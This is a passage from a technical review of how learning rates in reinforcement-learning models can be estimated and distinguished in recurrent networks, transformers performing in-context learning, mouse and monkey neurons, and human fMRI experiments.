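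The published experiments come close to this third test but do not carry it out. In 2016 Wang and colleagues trained the network for changing reward probabilities with a step size of 0.001, twenty times the step size in the 2018 paper, and both networks learned faster when volatility was high. The tasks and other training settings also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. For their 2016 bandits with fixed probabilities, Wang and colleagues trained 100 networks with randomly chosen step sizes. These networks would have suited the test well, but the team reported the performance of the best five, not how α varied with step size.

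The two numbers can coincide. Take a simple Q-learner, which stores one value for each machine and goes on updating it during the test. If its loss is half the squared prediction error, ½(r − V)², the gradient with respect to V is −δ, and the optimiser's rule becomes

V ← V + ηδ

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with α = η. The weights are the values, so a researcher who fits α to enough of this agent's choices recovers the step size η.

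The learning rate and the step size can easily differ when V is a weighted sum w·x of input features x. The same derivation then changes the weights by ηδx, which changes the value by ηδ times the squared length of x. If the input has a 1 for the chosen machine and another 1 that is always on, the squared length is 2. With η = 0.1, the chosen machine's value changes by 0.2δ, and the other machine's value changes by 0.1δ because it shares the second weight. Optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp weaken the relation further because they rescale each weight's step according to its recent gradients.

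How often the weights change during training also affects what kind of learner the network becomes. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to choose between two options whose reward probabilities repeatedly changed. They updated the weights only once per 500-trial session, with a step size of 0.0005. They note that networks updated after every trial learn from trial to trial by changing their weights, as in standard deep Q-learning. With one update per session, the weights stay fixed within the session, so the network has to carry recent outcomes in its activity.

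### A similar separation in mice

Hattori and colleagues also trained mice on this task, in which the mice licked one of two spouts for water and the better spout changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice came to rely more on recent rewards when choosing. The researchers asked whether this slow learning across sessions and the fast learning from trial to trial both need changes in synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes.

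The researchers used a light-activated protein to approximate setting a mouse's step size to zero in this one region. The protein blocks CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons need for lasting increases in synaptic strength, but leaves existing connections intact. The researchers activated it for three seconds after every choice throughout 30 training sessions. The five treated mice were slower than five control mice to improve and to base their choices on past rewards. In five other mice that were already experts, the same treatment on alternate days had no detectable effect.

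Silencing the region's activity in experts produced the opposite pattern. The influence of past rewards on choice largely disappeared on silenced trials and mostly returned on the following trials. Trial-by-trial learning in experts thus appears to depend on activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and not on CaMKII-dependent changes to its synapses, much as in a network with frozen weights.

The match with a frozen network is only partial. An experiment with five mice could miss a small effect, and synapses elsewhere in the brain could still change. Hattori and colleagues point out that the treatment leaves other forms of plasticity in place, such as short-term changes in how much transmitter a neuron releases. They also measured the influence of recent rewards with a regression instead of comparing fitted values of α, so the experiment separates two learning processes more directly than it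 separates two learning rates.

### A step size inside the weights

Language models also learn from examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed. In one account of this in-context learning, training builds another step size into the network, separate from the optimiser's own. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) studied small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each prompt contained input-output pairs (x_i, y_i) from a linear rule, followed by a new input q whose output the network had to predict. The rule differed between prompts.

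Suppose a learner starts with a linear model whose weights are all zero and takes one gradient step on the squared error over N examples. Its prediction is then

ŷ = (η_c / N) × Σ y_i (x_i · q)

where η_c is the in-context step size. An attention layer without the usual softmax can compute exactly this. It compares q with each x_i by a dot product, multiplies each y_i by the result and adds them up. For instance, if the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input is 3, the formula gives 15η_c. With η_c = 0.4 the prediction is 6, which is correct, and with η_c = 0.2 it is 3.

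Von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer with the Adam optimiser, which has its own step size. The trained layer made nearly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best η_c, which the researchers had found by a separate search over 10,000 tasks. Both also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. After correcting for scale, the researchers could average the trained weights with weights they had constructed by hand, and the resulting layer worked equally well. These results are strong evidence that these small networks perform gradient descent.

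No single weight has to contain η_c. In the hand-built version, η_c is in the matrix that scales the layer's output. But predictions depend only on the product of that matrix and the part that compares inputs, so one can multiply the matrix by any number and divide the other part by the same number without changing a prediction. Networks with five different layers also needed a separate step size for each layer.

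η_c also need not equal the α that a researcher would fit. With ten examples, every input equal to 1, and η_c = 1, the formula gives the plain average of the ten outputs. The latest output has a weight of 0.1, whereas a Rescorla-Wagner learner with α = 1 would give it a weight of 1. All ten outputs have equal weight, so no single α describes this learner exactly.

Later work has complicated the idea of one fixed step size. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of training on random linear problems. They found that the best single layer takes a preconditioned step, in which a matrix replaces the single step size, so the step can be longer in some directions than in others.

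Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, restored the softmax and turned to classification. In their construction, the layer takes a gradient step in a space of similarities between examples, and the step size depends on the prompt:

step size = c / average of exp((x_i · q − 1) / σ²)

Here c and σ are constants in the weights, and all inputs have length 1. With σ = 1, the step size is c if every example coincides with the new input and about 2.7c if every example is at right angles to it. The network therefore computes the step size separately for each question. Unlike c, which stays constant, the step size behaves like a trial variable, and a researcher could look for its correlate by ordinary regression. Dragutinović and colleagues found that this adaptive step size was one of two crucial components in softmax attention's advantage over linear attention on difficult versions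 of their task. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes another rule of this general kind, since normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length and so scales it differently for different data.

It is much less certain that large language models work this way. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that the small networks were trained only on the kind of problem they later solved, while language models train on ordinary text. The hand-built weights also include η_c/N, where N is the number of examples, and it is unclear how fixed weights would adjust if N changed. At the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in some hand-built matrices would be zero, but a far smaller share of the real model's weights are near zero.

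Shen and colleagues also compared how in-context learning and gradient descent respond to the order of examples. LLaMA-7B's answers changed when they reordered eight examples in the prompt. This counts against a single gradient step on all the examples at once, which gives the same result in any order. It is weaker evidence against learning one example at a time, where order matters. However, the versions of gradient descent they tested, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam, also differed from the model in their sensitivity to order. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is an open hypothesis. A researcher can still fit α to a language model's choices, but a good fit does not show that the model performs gradient descent or that its weights contain a step size.

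## Reading a parameter from the time course of units that code variables

Although α is constant within a condition, it sets how quickly past rewards lose their influence on value, and the activity of any unit that codes value reflects this decline. A researcher can therefore estimate α from how long a past reward affects such a unit's activity, even if no unit's level of activity represents α.

### Response kernels

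Suppose a unit's activity is b + φV(t). Writing V as a weighted sum of past outcomes gives the effect on the unit of a reward k trials back, where k = 0 is the most recent reward:

weight(k) = φα(1 − α)^k

These weights together are the unit's response kernel. (Here k counts only the choices of the machine in question.)

We can infer little about α from the first weight alone, because φ is unknown. A unit with φ = 10 and α = 0.5 fires 5 extra spikes after a reward, and so does a unit with φ = 100 and α = 0.05. The next three weights are 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63 for the first unit and 4.75, 4.51 and 4.29 for the second. Each weight is 1 − α times the one before it, and this ratio does not depend on φ.

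Physiologists usually describe the same decay by a time constant τ, the number of trials in which the response falls to about 37% of its starting size. The learning rate is α = 1 − exp(−1/τ), so α = 0.5 corresponds to a τ of 1.4 trials and α = 0.05 to a τ of 19.5 trials. *Exponential history integration with diverse temporal scales in retrosplenial cortex* (Danskin, Hattori and colleagues, 2023) shows three neurons from one recording session in a mouse, with time constants of 0.81, 1.45 and 4.35 trials, or learning rates of 0.71, 0.50 and 0.21.

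To estimate a kernel, a researcher can regress the unit's activity on the last several rewards together. Sorting trials by one past reward and comparing the averages is less reliable. As Danskin and colleagues point out, animals tend to repeat choices and get similar outcomes on neighbouring trials, so the estimated effect of one trial includes part of the effect of the trial before it. In an artificial network with frozen weights, a cleaner method is to run the same history twice, changing one reward the second time, and measure the difference in activity over the next trials.

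Slow learning is hard to detect in a kernel. Suppose a unit has φ = 10 and noise of 4 spikes on each trial, and a random half of the trials are rewarded. After 200 trials, each weight has a standard error of about 0.57 spikes. With α = 0.5, the first three weights (5, 2.5 and 1.25) stand out from the noise, but with α = 0.05, no weight is larger than 0.5, which is less than one standard error. Fitting a single exponential curve to all the weights helps somewhat because it pools the evidence.

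A unit that codes prediction error has a different kernel. The current reward has weight φ, and earlier rewards have negative weights that shrink toward zero at the same rate as before. With φ = 10, the kernel begins 10, −5, −2.5 for α = 0.5 and 10, −0.5, −0.48 for α = 0.05. At the lower learning rate, the unit is hard to distinguish from one that responds only to the current reward.

The learning rate α can also affect dopamine activity averaged over trials. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so they have little room to signal negative errors by firing less. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) argue in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* that this makes their average activity ramp up towards the time of the reward when a cue predicts reward only some of the time. Other researchers had seen such a ramp and interpreted it as a signal of uncertainty. With an unreliable cue, positive and negative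 errors never stop, and learning passes them back to earlier moments in the trial. They would cancel in the average if neurons signalled them equally, but the dips for negative errors are too shallow. The height of the ramp depends on α, but it must also depend on the depth of the dips, so one can't work out α from the ramp without knowing how shallow the dips are.

### How little a wrong learning rate matters

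If α strongly affects a unit's activity, then V and δ calculated with the wrong α should fit that activity badly. Wilson and Niv (2015) calculated how badly in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* (fMRI, functional magnetic resonance imaging, measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity.) They first showed that, when regressors are scaled to the same variance, using the wrong regressor multiplies the coupling coefficient by ρ, the correlation between the wrong regressor and the right one. They then derived ρ for regressors calculated with two learning rates, α₁ and α₂.

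When outcomes are independent from trial to trial, the derivation is short. Let the outcomes have variance s². Over a long session, the variance of V is s²α/(2 − α), and the covariance between the two series of values is s²α₁α₂/(α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂). This gives

ρ(V) = √[α₁α₂(2 − α₁)(2 − α₂)] / (α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂)

ρ(δ) = (α₁ + α₂)√[(2 − α₁)(2 − α₂)] / [2(α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂)]

For the slow and fast learners, with α = 0.05 and α = 0.5, the variances of V are 0.026s² and 0.333s² and the covariance is 0.048s², so the correlation between their values, ρ(V), is 0.52. The prediction error also includes the current reward, which is the same for both learners. This adds s² to both variances and to the covariance, raising the correlation between their prediction errors, ρ(δ), to 0.90. ρ(δ) cannot fall below 1/√2, or about 0.71, however different the learning rates are, whereas ρ(V) can approach zero.

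The effect on statistical significance is often small. Wilson and Niv give the t statistic, the coefficient divided by its standard error, as

t = ρC√[(T − 2) / (1 + C²(1 − ρ²))]

where T is the number of trials and C is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. With 50 trials and C = 1, which they call fairly typical for fMRI, the right α gives t = 6.9. If the brain learns at 0.05 and the researcher assumes 0.5, a prediction-error signal still gives 5.7 and a value signal 2.7. Both would pass the usual 5% test. With C = 11 the same mistake cuts the t statistic for δ from 76 to 14, so a strong signal makes it much easier to tell which α is right.

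Wilson and Niv checked this against two existing datasets, repeating each analysis with every learning rate from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01. In one dataset, 16 people chose between stimuli with fixed payoffs, including one that paid 40 cents or nothing with equal probability. In the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that receives many dopamine connections, the coefficients for value and prediction error barely depended on the learning rate. For most participants, the log-likelihood of the brain data differed by less than 2 between the best and worst learning rates, which statisticians consider hardly worth mentioning.

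In the other dataset, 16 people made 300 choices among four options whose average payoffs drifted. Drift changes the correlations because recent rewards now predict the next one. With settings close to those of this experiment, Wilson and Niv's formulas give correlations of 0.87 for V and 0.61 for δ between learning rates of 0.05 and 0.5, so prediction error is now the more sensitive of the two. As predicted, the coefficient for δ changed with α more than the coefficient for V did in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe. The signal was also much stronger here (C was 11, against 0.4 in the nucleus accumbens), and the learning rate that best fitted the brain data averaged 0.36, with a standard error of 0.08.

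The same region appeared to code different variables depending on the learning rate, α, that Wilson and Niv assumed. Prediction error, δ, was significant at a low α, and value was significant at a high one. Value hardly changes when α is low, so δ follows the drifting outcomes, whereas value itself follows them when α is high. The region may therefore simply respond to the size of the outcome.

The best regressor and task therefore depend on what the researcher wants to know. To find out where the brain carries a prediction-error signal, δ with independent outcomes is a good choice because almost any α will do, although δ is then also hard to distinguish from reward. To measure α itself, the researcher needs a regressor that changes when α does, which means V if outcomes are independent and δ if they drift slowly. More trials and less noise help in either case. Wilson and Niv recommend simulating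 the task beforehand to see how well the regressors can be told apart, and doing the same for other parameters, such as β or the discount rate. Even when a wrong α is good enough to detect a signal, it can produce false group differences when researchers compare the signal's size between people.

### A regressor for the error in α

Instead of repeating the regression for a hundred learning rates, one can add a regressor that measures how far the assumed α is from the right one. Since δ(t) falls by as much as V(t) rises, differentiating the learning rule with respect to α gives

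∂V(t+1)/∂α = (1 − α)∂V(t)/∂α + δ(t)

This series, the sensitivity of value to the learning rate, starts at zero because the starting value does not depend on α. The researcher can calculate it with one more line of code, using the δ they already have. For the fast learner in the slot-machine example, the series is 0, 0.5, 0.5, −0.625 and 0.25 over the five trials.

If the researcher assumes a learning rate α₀ and the true one is α, then

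V(t; α) ≈ V(t; α₀) + (α − α₀) × ∂V(t)/∂α

For example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 should lower the value on trial 4 by 0.1 × 0.625, from 0.438 to 0.375. The full calculation gives 0.368. A regression with both terms therefore gives coefficients of φ for value and φ(α − α₀) for sensitivity, and dividing the second by the first gives α − α₀. Because the sensitivity varies from trial to trial, the regression can separate it from the intercept, which it cannot do for α itself. The same method works for prediction error, with the sign of the sensitivity reversed.

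The approximation is accurate only near α₀. For the slow learner, it gives a value of 0.72 on trial 4, but the true value is 0.52. A researcher should set α₀ to the new estimate and repeat the regression until the estimate stops changing. The ratio is also very unstable for a unit with a weak value signal, because it divides one noisy number by another that is close to zero.

*Cortical and Hippocampal Correlates of Deliberation during Model-Based Decisions for Rewards* used an approximation of this kind to estimate a separate learning rate for each brain region. Participants identified images in a sequence where each image made some successors more likely, and their reaction times suggested a fast and a slow learning process. The trial variable was uncertainty about the next image, which depends on how fast the learner updates its predictions. The estimated learning rate was 0.507 in the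 caudate and 0.099 in the hippocampus, a significant difference. When the same people later made choices for reward, the learning rate estimated from hippocampal activity was 0.018. This was less than a fifth of the earlier hippocampal estimate, but the difference was not significant. The paper notes that such a test can never establish that two learning rates are the same.

Simulations of 5,000 artificial participants show more clearly how well an extra regressor works. A cue predicted reward with a probability that drifted over 200 trials, and each participant's brain signal followed the prediction error. Participants differed in α, from 0.2 to 0.7, and in reinforcer efficacy, λ, from 0.75 to 1.25. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the volatile Kalman filter.) Reinforcer efficacy multiplies the reward (δ = λr − V). It determines the level at which value settles, while α determines how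 quickly value gets there.

When δ was the only regressor and was calculated with α = 0.2 for everyone, its coefficient depended mostly on λ (t = 201) and much less on α (t = −46). This is because, once the starting value no longer has much influence, doubling λ in the model doubles every value and every prediction error, just as doubling φ doubles the unit's response. A larger coefficient in one person than in another is therefore more likely to reflect reinforcer efficacy or a stronger brain signal than faster learning.

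The simulations then included a second regressor, the rate of change of δ across trials, calculated with α = 0.45. This derivative is over trials, not with respect to α, but both derivatives involve subtracting the previous trial's error. The coefficient on the new regressor depended strongly on α (t = 395) and hardly at all on λ (t ≈ 1). Another version gave much the same result using the difference between the prediction errors for α = 0.7 and α = 0.2, a coarse form of the sensitivity to α.

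With realistic fMRI noise, the method worked much better for groups than for individuals. When the strength of the blood-flow response also varied between participants, the new coefficient correlated with α at 0.21 after 25 trials and 0.68 after 400. The estimates were not very repeatable, and two runs of 100 trials from the same simulated person, with identical parameters, had an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.17. Even with 400 trials, adding the extra regressor improved the score on a standard model-comparison criterion in only about 12% of participants. This fits Wilson and Niv's finding that α usually has little effect on the signal.

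### Units with their own time constants

Recordings suggest that units do not all inherit the same α, although the calculations so far have assumed that they do. Researchers measured kernels in 681 neurons from three cortical areas of six monkeys playing matching pennies, a game in which the monkey wins if it picks the same target as a computer. The game suits measuring kernels because the rewards come in a nearly random order. In 537 neurons, the effect of a reward faded exponentially or as the sum of two exponentials. Most time constants were shorter than a trial, but about a fifth of all the neurons had a longer one, and some lasted for many trials.

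The data do not favour the explanation that the whole brain shares a single learning rate that changes from day to day. Neurons' time constants were fairly stable within a session (correlation 0.77 between the two halves), but those of simultaneously recorded neurons were not significantly correlated (0.07). Across sessions, neurons' time constants correlated only weakly with the one fitted to the monkey's choices (0.12). One neuron's kernel therefore provides very little information about the animal's α.

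Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, reported a similar spread in prediction errors. They measured dopamine release in three parts of the striatum while rats poked their noses into ports for rewards whose probability shifted between 10% and 90%. For each part, they found the learning rate whose prediction errors best matched the dopamine signal. This rate was highest in the dorsolateral striatum, which is more involved in movement, and lowest in the ventral striatum. The rats' behaviour showed similar reward expectations whichever part was being recorded, so differences in behaviour are unlikely to explain the result.

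*Simultaneous representation of a spectrum of dynamically changing value estimates* (Meder, Kolling and colleagues, 2017) fitted a learning rate to every voxel in the human brain. Seventeen people chose between two options in a stable period, when one option paid off 75% of the time, and in a volatile period, when the better option changed every 20 trials. The researchers ran the same regression with 30 learning rates from 0.01 to 0.99 and assigned each voxel the one with the largest coefficient. In the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the inferior parietal lobule, neighbouring voxels tended to have similar learning rates, and a voxel's position explained 10% to 18% of the variation in learning rate. Learning rates in both regions were higher in the volatile period.

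These maps depend on small differences between regressors. Three components captured 99.63% of the variance in the reward estimates for all the learning rates, so these estimates contain far fewer than 30 distinct patterns. The procedure also gives every voxel a best learning rate, including voxels whose activity is unrelated to value. Meder and colleagues therefore first checked that the three components improved the fit in the regions they studied. The spatial pattern and the absence of any volatility effect in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex make pure noise an unlikely explanation. But a voxel contains many neurons, and if some have high learning rates and others low ones, the voxel's best learning rate could rise merely because the neurons with high rates became more active.

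### One fitted learning rate from many units

If units learn at different speeds, the α fitted to behaviour may not match the learning rate of any of them. Suppose an agent chooses by the average of two values for each option, one learned with α = 0.5 and the other with α = 0.05. Its weights on the four most recent rewards, starting with the latest, are then 0.275, 0.149, 0.085 and 0.053. The drop from the first weight to the second implies a learning rate of 0.46, but by the tenth weight the decline has slowed to the rate expected from α = 0.06. No single exponential can fit these weights, because an exponential falls by the same proportion at every step.

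A Rescorla-Wagner model would still describe the agent well. With independent outcomes, the value series that best matches the average has α ≈ 0.41 and correlates with it at 0.99, so a researcher who fitted the model would infer a learning rate that neither component has. With payoffs that drift as in Wilson and Niv's second dataset, the best match has α ≈ 0.14, again with a correlation of 0.99. The estimates differ, although the agent is the same, because the slow component hardly changes when outcomes are independent and most of the variation in the average comes from the fast one. When payoffs drift, both components change. A mixture of this kind could explain part of the difference in fitted learning rates that Eckstein and colleagues found when the same people did different tasks.

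Mice behave somewhat like this agent. Danskin and colleagues analysed 74 sessions from 14 mice on a two-spout task like the one Hattori and colleagues used. They found that a hyperbola, which has a steep start and a long tail, described the influence of past rewards on choice better than an exponential did. For individual neurons, the exponential was the better description in all five cortical areas examined. The neurons' time constants varied widely. The median was 2.7 trials in the retrosplenial cortex, which lies near the midline towards the back of the brain, and between 1.3 and 1.8 trials in the other areas. Estimates from the two halves of a session correlated at 0.42 on average, so measurement error does not explain all of the variation.

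The team then predicted the mice's choices from a weighted sum of exponentials, with time constants drawn at random from the recorded neurons. Fewer than ten exponentials predicted choices about as well as the hyperbola did, and the fewest were needed when the time constants came from the retrosplenial cortex. Silencing that region reduced the influence of past rewards on choice and made that influence less hyperbolic, while silencing either of two other areas had no detectable effect. This supports a role for the region but does not establish that the brain forms such a sum. Danskin and colleagues also note that a habit of repeating choices, whatever their outcome, could produce some of the long tail.

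In such a system, the learning rate of the whole animal depends on the units' time constants and on how strongly each unit influences the choice. Danskin and colleagues point out that an animal could learn faster in a volatile environment if its neurons shortened their time constants, or if the neurons did not change but downstream circuits gave more weight to the fast ones. In the second case, the change would be in the connections from the neurons to the circuit that makes the choice. The fitted α would rise while every neuron's kernel stayed the same, so a researcher who measured only the kernels would miss the change.

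## Experiments that change the parameter while matching the trial variables

Making a task more volatile raises people's learning rates, but it also changes what they expect and how often outcomes surprise them. A matched design avoids this confound by varying the parameter between conditions while keeping the trial variables the same at the moment of measurement.

### Stable and volatile blocks

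In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. The screen showed how much each colour would pay, but people had to learn from experience which colour was more likely to be correct. In a stable block of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile block of 170 trials, the probability switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile block first. Behrens and colleagues fitted a separate learning rate, α, to the later part of each block, and it was higher in the volatile block whichever block came first (t(17) = 2.91). *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* later found the same pattern, with mean fitted learning rates of 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55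 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility.

Behrens and colleagues also built a Bayesian learner, a model that estimates the reward probability and its volatility and updates both after every outcome. It predicted people's choices better (log-likelihood −1,432) than a Rescorla-Wagner model with a separate learning rate (α) for each block (−1,478) or one with a single α (−1,516). The learning rate therefore probably changed within blocks as well as between them.

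Eighteen people then did a shorter version in an MRI scanner, with 60 stable and 60 volatile trials. When they saw the outcome of a trial, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex increased with the Bayesian learner's estimate of volatility. No other region passed the statistical threshold. The difference in learning rate between the blocks was only a trend in the scanner.

This analysis could not have found a region that encodes α as a steady level of activity, such as one whose activity rose at the start of the volatile block and stayed high. The volatility estimate changed more slowly than the slow fluctuations in the fMRI signal, so Behrens and colleagues could test only whether volatility altered the response to an event within a trial. They point out that their result does not show where the brain computes or stores volatility.

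### What else changes with volatility

When the better colour switches, people get a run of surprising outcomes, become unsure which colour is now better, and make larger prediction errors until they adjust. Someone who knows that blue is correct 80% of the time has an average absolute prediction error of 0.32. Just after a switch they have not noticed, this rises to 0.68.

Behrens and colleagues took several of these differences into account. They set the better option's reward probability at 80% in the volatile block and 75% in the stable one, so that reward would seem equally likely in both despite the misses around each switch. The effect of volatility remained when they added ten other explanatory variables to the regression, including the reward, the size of the prediction error, reaction time and the recent variability of rewards. Uncertainty was harder to separate from volatility,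 because in the Bayesian learner volatility affects the learning rate through uncertainty about the reward probability. Either quantity alone explained the cingulate activity, and when both were in the regression, each explained a slightly different part of it.

Another group found that the anterior cingulate was more active when reward was stable but highly unpredictable than when it was volatile, which is hard to reconcile with a cingulate signal for volatility or for α. The average prediction error was largest in the unpredictable condition, so the region may follow errors. *The influence of the noradrenergic system on optimal control of neural plasticity* discusses this result and reports a newer experiment by the same group, which measured pupil size, an indirect sign of activity in the brainstem nucleus that supplies noradrenaline. Pupil size during the choice, before the outcome, did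 seem to follow volatility.

McGuire, Nassar and colleagues (2014), in *Functionally dissociable influences on learning rate in a dynamic environment*, separated some of these influences. They asked 32 people to place a bucket where they expected a bag of money to fall from a hidden helicopter. The helicopter usually stayed in place but sometimes moved, and the bags fell around it with a standard deviation of 10 or 25 units on a 300-unit screen. People stated a prediction on every trial, so McGuire and colleagues could measure the learning rate directly, as Nassar and Gold recommend. The model they compared it with calculates the learning rate as

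α = surprise + uncertainty × (1 − surprise)

Surprise is the probability that the helicopter has just moved. Uncertainty is the share of the model's predictive uncertainty that comes from not knowing where the helicopter is, rather than from the scatter of the bags.

The two levels of scatter separate surprise from the size of the error. Suppose a person is almost sure where the helicopter was and a bag lands 40 units away. If the standard deviation is 10, Bayes' rule gives a 97% probability that the helicopter has moved, and if it is 25, only 10%. The person should therefore move the bucket a long way in the first case and only a little in the second, although the error is the same. Surprise can also be separated from uncertainty, because surprise is high on the trial when the helicopter moves and uncertainty is high for several trials afterwards. A surprise of 0.5 with an uncertainty of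 0.2 gives α = 0.6, and so does a surprise of 0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.5, so a region that encodes α should respond equally to both.

McGuire and colleagues also varied reward, by filling each bag at random with coins that were worth money or worthless. A bag's value did not predict where the next one would fall, but people moved the bucket slightly further after a valuable bag. Parts of the visual cortex responded selectively to surprise, the posterior parietal cortex and the front of the prefrontal cortex to uncertainty, and the ventral striatum to reward. Seven regions responded to all three, including part of the dorsomedial frontal cortex a little above the area Behrens and colleagues had found.

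These seven regions are the best candidates for encoding α, since a region that encodes α should respond to anything that raises the learning rate. But surprise, uncertainty and reward may all increase arousal too, and McGuire and colleagues suggest that the regions might share an input from the noradrenaline system. A region that encodes α should also follow the changes in people's learning rates that surprise, uncertainty and reward do not explain. Of the seven regions, only one in the left parietal cortex clearly did so. Two other areas, both in dorsomedial frontal cortex, followed these unexplained changes but did not respond to surprise, uncertainty or reward.

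The choice of task affects which regions look like learning-rate regions. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* explains that learning rate should vary mostly with surprise when people predict a magnitude, such as a position, and mostly with uncertainty when they estimate a probability. A region that encodes only surprise could therefore be mistaken for a learning-rate region in the helicopter task but not in the blue-and-green task. Testing the same region in both tasks would help show whether it encodes learning rate or only surprise.

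In McGuire and colleagues' model, α varies from trial to trial, so they could look for its correlates with ordinary regression. When α is constant within each condition, the researcher must compare conditions and ensure that V and δ do not also differ between them.

### Why identical outcomes do not match V and δ

The obvious way to match two conditions is to give the agent the same outcomes in both. But V and δ depend on α as well as on the outcomes. Suppose the learning rate is α₁ in one condition and α₂ in the other, and let D(t) be the value in the second condition minus the value in the first. The learning rule gives

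D(t+1) = (1 − α₂)D(t) + (α₂ − α₁)δ₁(t)

where δ₁(t) is the prediction error in the first condition. If both conditions start from the same value, D(1) = 0 and the first outcome produces the same error in both. After the first update, D(2) = (α₂ − α₁)δ₁(1). For the slow and fast learners from the slot-machine example, this is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, which is the gap between their values of 0.525 and 0.750 on trial 2. Their prediction errors on that trial differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. Old differences fade, but every new error adds another.

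Giving the two conditions different outcomes does not keep both V and δ matched either. If V and δ are equal on one trial, the next values are V + α₁δ and V + α₂δ, which differ unless δ is zero. If outcomes could be any size, a researcher could raise both learners' values from 0.5 to 0.6 with an outcome of 0.7 for the fast learner and 2.5 for the slow one, but their errors would be 0.2 and 2.

After a long run of identical outcomes, both values approach the outcome and both errors approach zero. But a slow learner whose value starts at 0.5 needs 77 wins to bring it within 0.01 of 1. By then, the learner may have concluded that the task is stable and changed its learning rate.

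That leaves two useful moments after a reset, when the agent starts again from the same value in both conditions. Before the first outcome, V is equal and there is no error yet. At the first outcome, V and δ are both equal, but the update αδ is 0.25 for the fast learner and 0.025 for the slow one. The first outcome can therefore separate a unit that encodes δ, whose coupling coefficient φ is the same in both conditions, from one that encodes αδ, whose φ is ten times as large in the fast condition. This separation is impossible within a single condition.

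Both moments are useful only if the agent already knows which condition it is in. Behrens and colleagues' participants had to infer volatility from the outcomes, so by the time their learning rates differed, their values and errors also differed. A matched design needs a cue, such as a place, that the agent has learned to associate with a learning rate.

### The crab-fishing experiment

*Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* (Simoens, Braem and colleagues, 2025) used such a cue. In its game, a boat takes the player to one of six locations around an island, where the player drops a cage several times to catch crabs. On each drop, five crabs come out of one point in the sand and disperse. These points scatter around a centre that stays fixed during each visit and changes between visits. The locations differ in how far the centre tends to be from the middle of the screen (the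 spread) and in how widely the points scatter around the centre (the noise).

If the player starts in the middle of the screen, the best learning rate for the first outcome is spread² / (spread² + noise²), which is the Kalman gain on the first trial. There were two locations of each kind:

| Location | Spread (SD, % of screen width) | Noise (SD, % of screen width) | Best first learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
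| Low noise | 18.75 | 6.25 | 0.9 |
| Medium noise | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| High noise | 6.25 | 18.75 | 0.1 |

The player had to make the first cage drop of each visit in the middle of the screen, so the action and the prediction were the same at every location. The first errors are also very similar, because the distance of the first crabs from the middle depends on the spread and the noise together. Simoens and colleagues describe these errors as identical at all three noise levels and report that the feedback data confirmed this. By the standard deviations they give, the errors match exactly only between low and high noise, and those at the medium-noise locations should be about a tenth smaller.

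The player then chose where to make the second drop. The distance the cage moved, divided by the first error, gives the learning rate directly. Because the first errors were so similar, differences in learning rate between locations must come from what people had learned on earlier visits.

In the first experiment, 50 people made 60 visits of ten drops each. Their learning rate after the first outcome was higher at low-noise than at high-noise locations (t(49) = 2.90). This difference was significant only in the second half of the session, but the change between halves was not significant. In the second experiment, 53 people made 120 visits in an MRI scanner, half of which had only two drops to give more data on the start of a visit. The learning rate differed between all three noise levels, and these differences grew over the session (F(6, 312) = 2.82, p = 0.011). The difference between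 low and high noise was not significant in the first quarter but was clear by the third (t(52) = 4.16).

Learning rates also fell within each visit, towards about 0.3. The best-fitting model had a separate starting α for each noise level and adjusted it based on the size of recent errors, much as in the Pearce-Hall hybrid. In the second experiment, this model scored only slightly better than a version with one common starting α (a predictive score 43 higher, with a standard error of 34), so the direct measurements after the first outcome are stronger evidence that the starting α differed between noise levels.

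The scanner analysis included 49 people and used the first of the two matched moments. Each visit began with a picture of the boat at its new location, shown for three to seven seconds before the first drop. Simoens and colleagues analysed this period with representational similarity analysis, which compares patterns of activity across many voxels. They measured how much the patterns in small spheres throughout the brain differed between each pair of locations, and tested whether they differed more between locations whose best learning rates differed more.

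This was the case in parts of the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides, as the researchers had predicted, and in a large area of the occipital cortex, which processes vision. The occipital result probably reflects where the boat was, because nearby locations tended to have similar learning rates. The two low-noise locations were next to each other, and the two high-noise ones were on the opposite side of the island. Across the pairs in the analysis, the distance between two locations correlated at 0.63 with the difference in their best learning rates.

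Simoens and colleagues compared the two halves of the session to separate position from learning rate. People see the boat's position from the start, but they have to learn which learning rate suits each location. In the occipital area, position explained the patterns better than learning rate did, and this difference did not change over time. In the central orbitofrontal cortex, the match with learning rate rose from the first half to the second while the match with position stayed the same (interaction F(1, 48) = 13.08, p < 0.001, significant after correction for the six subregions tested).

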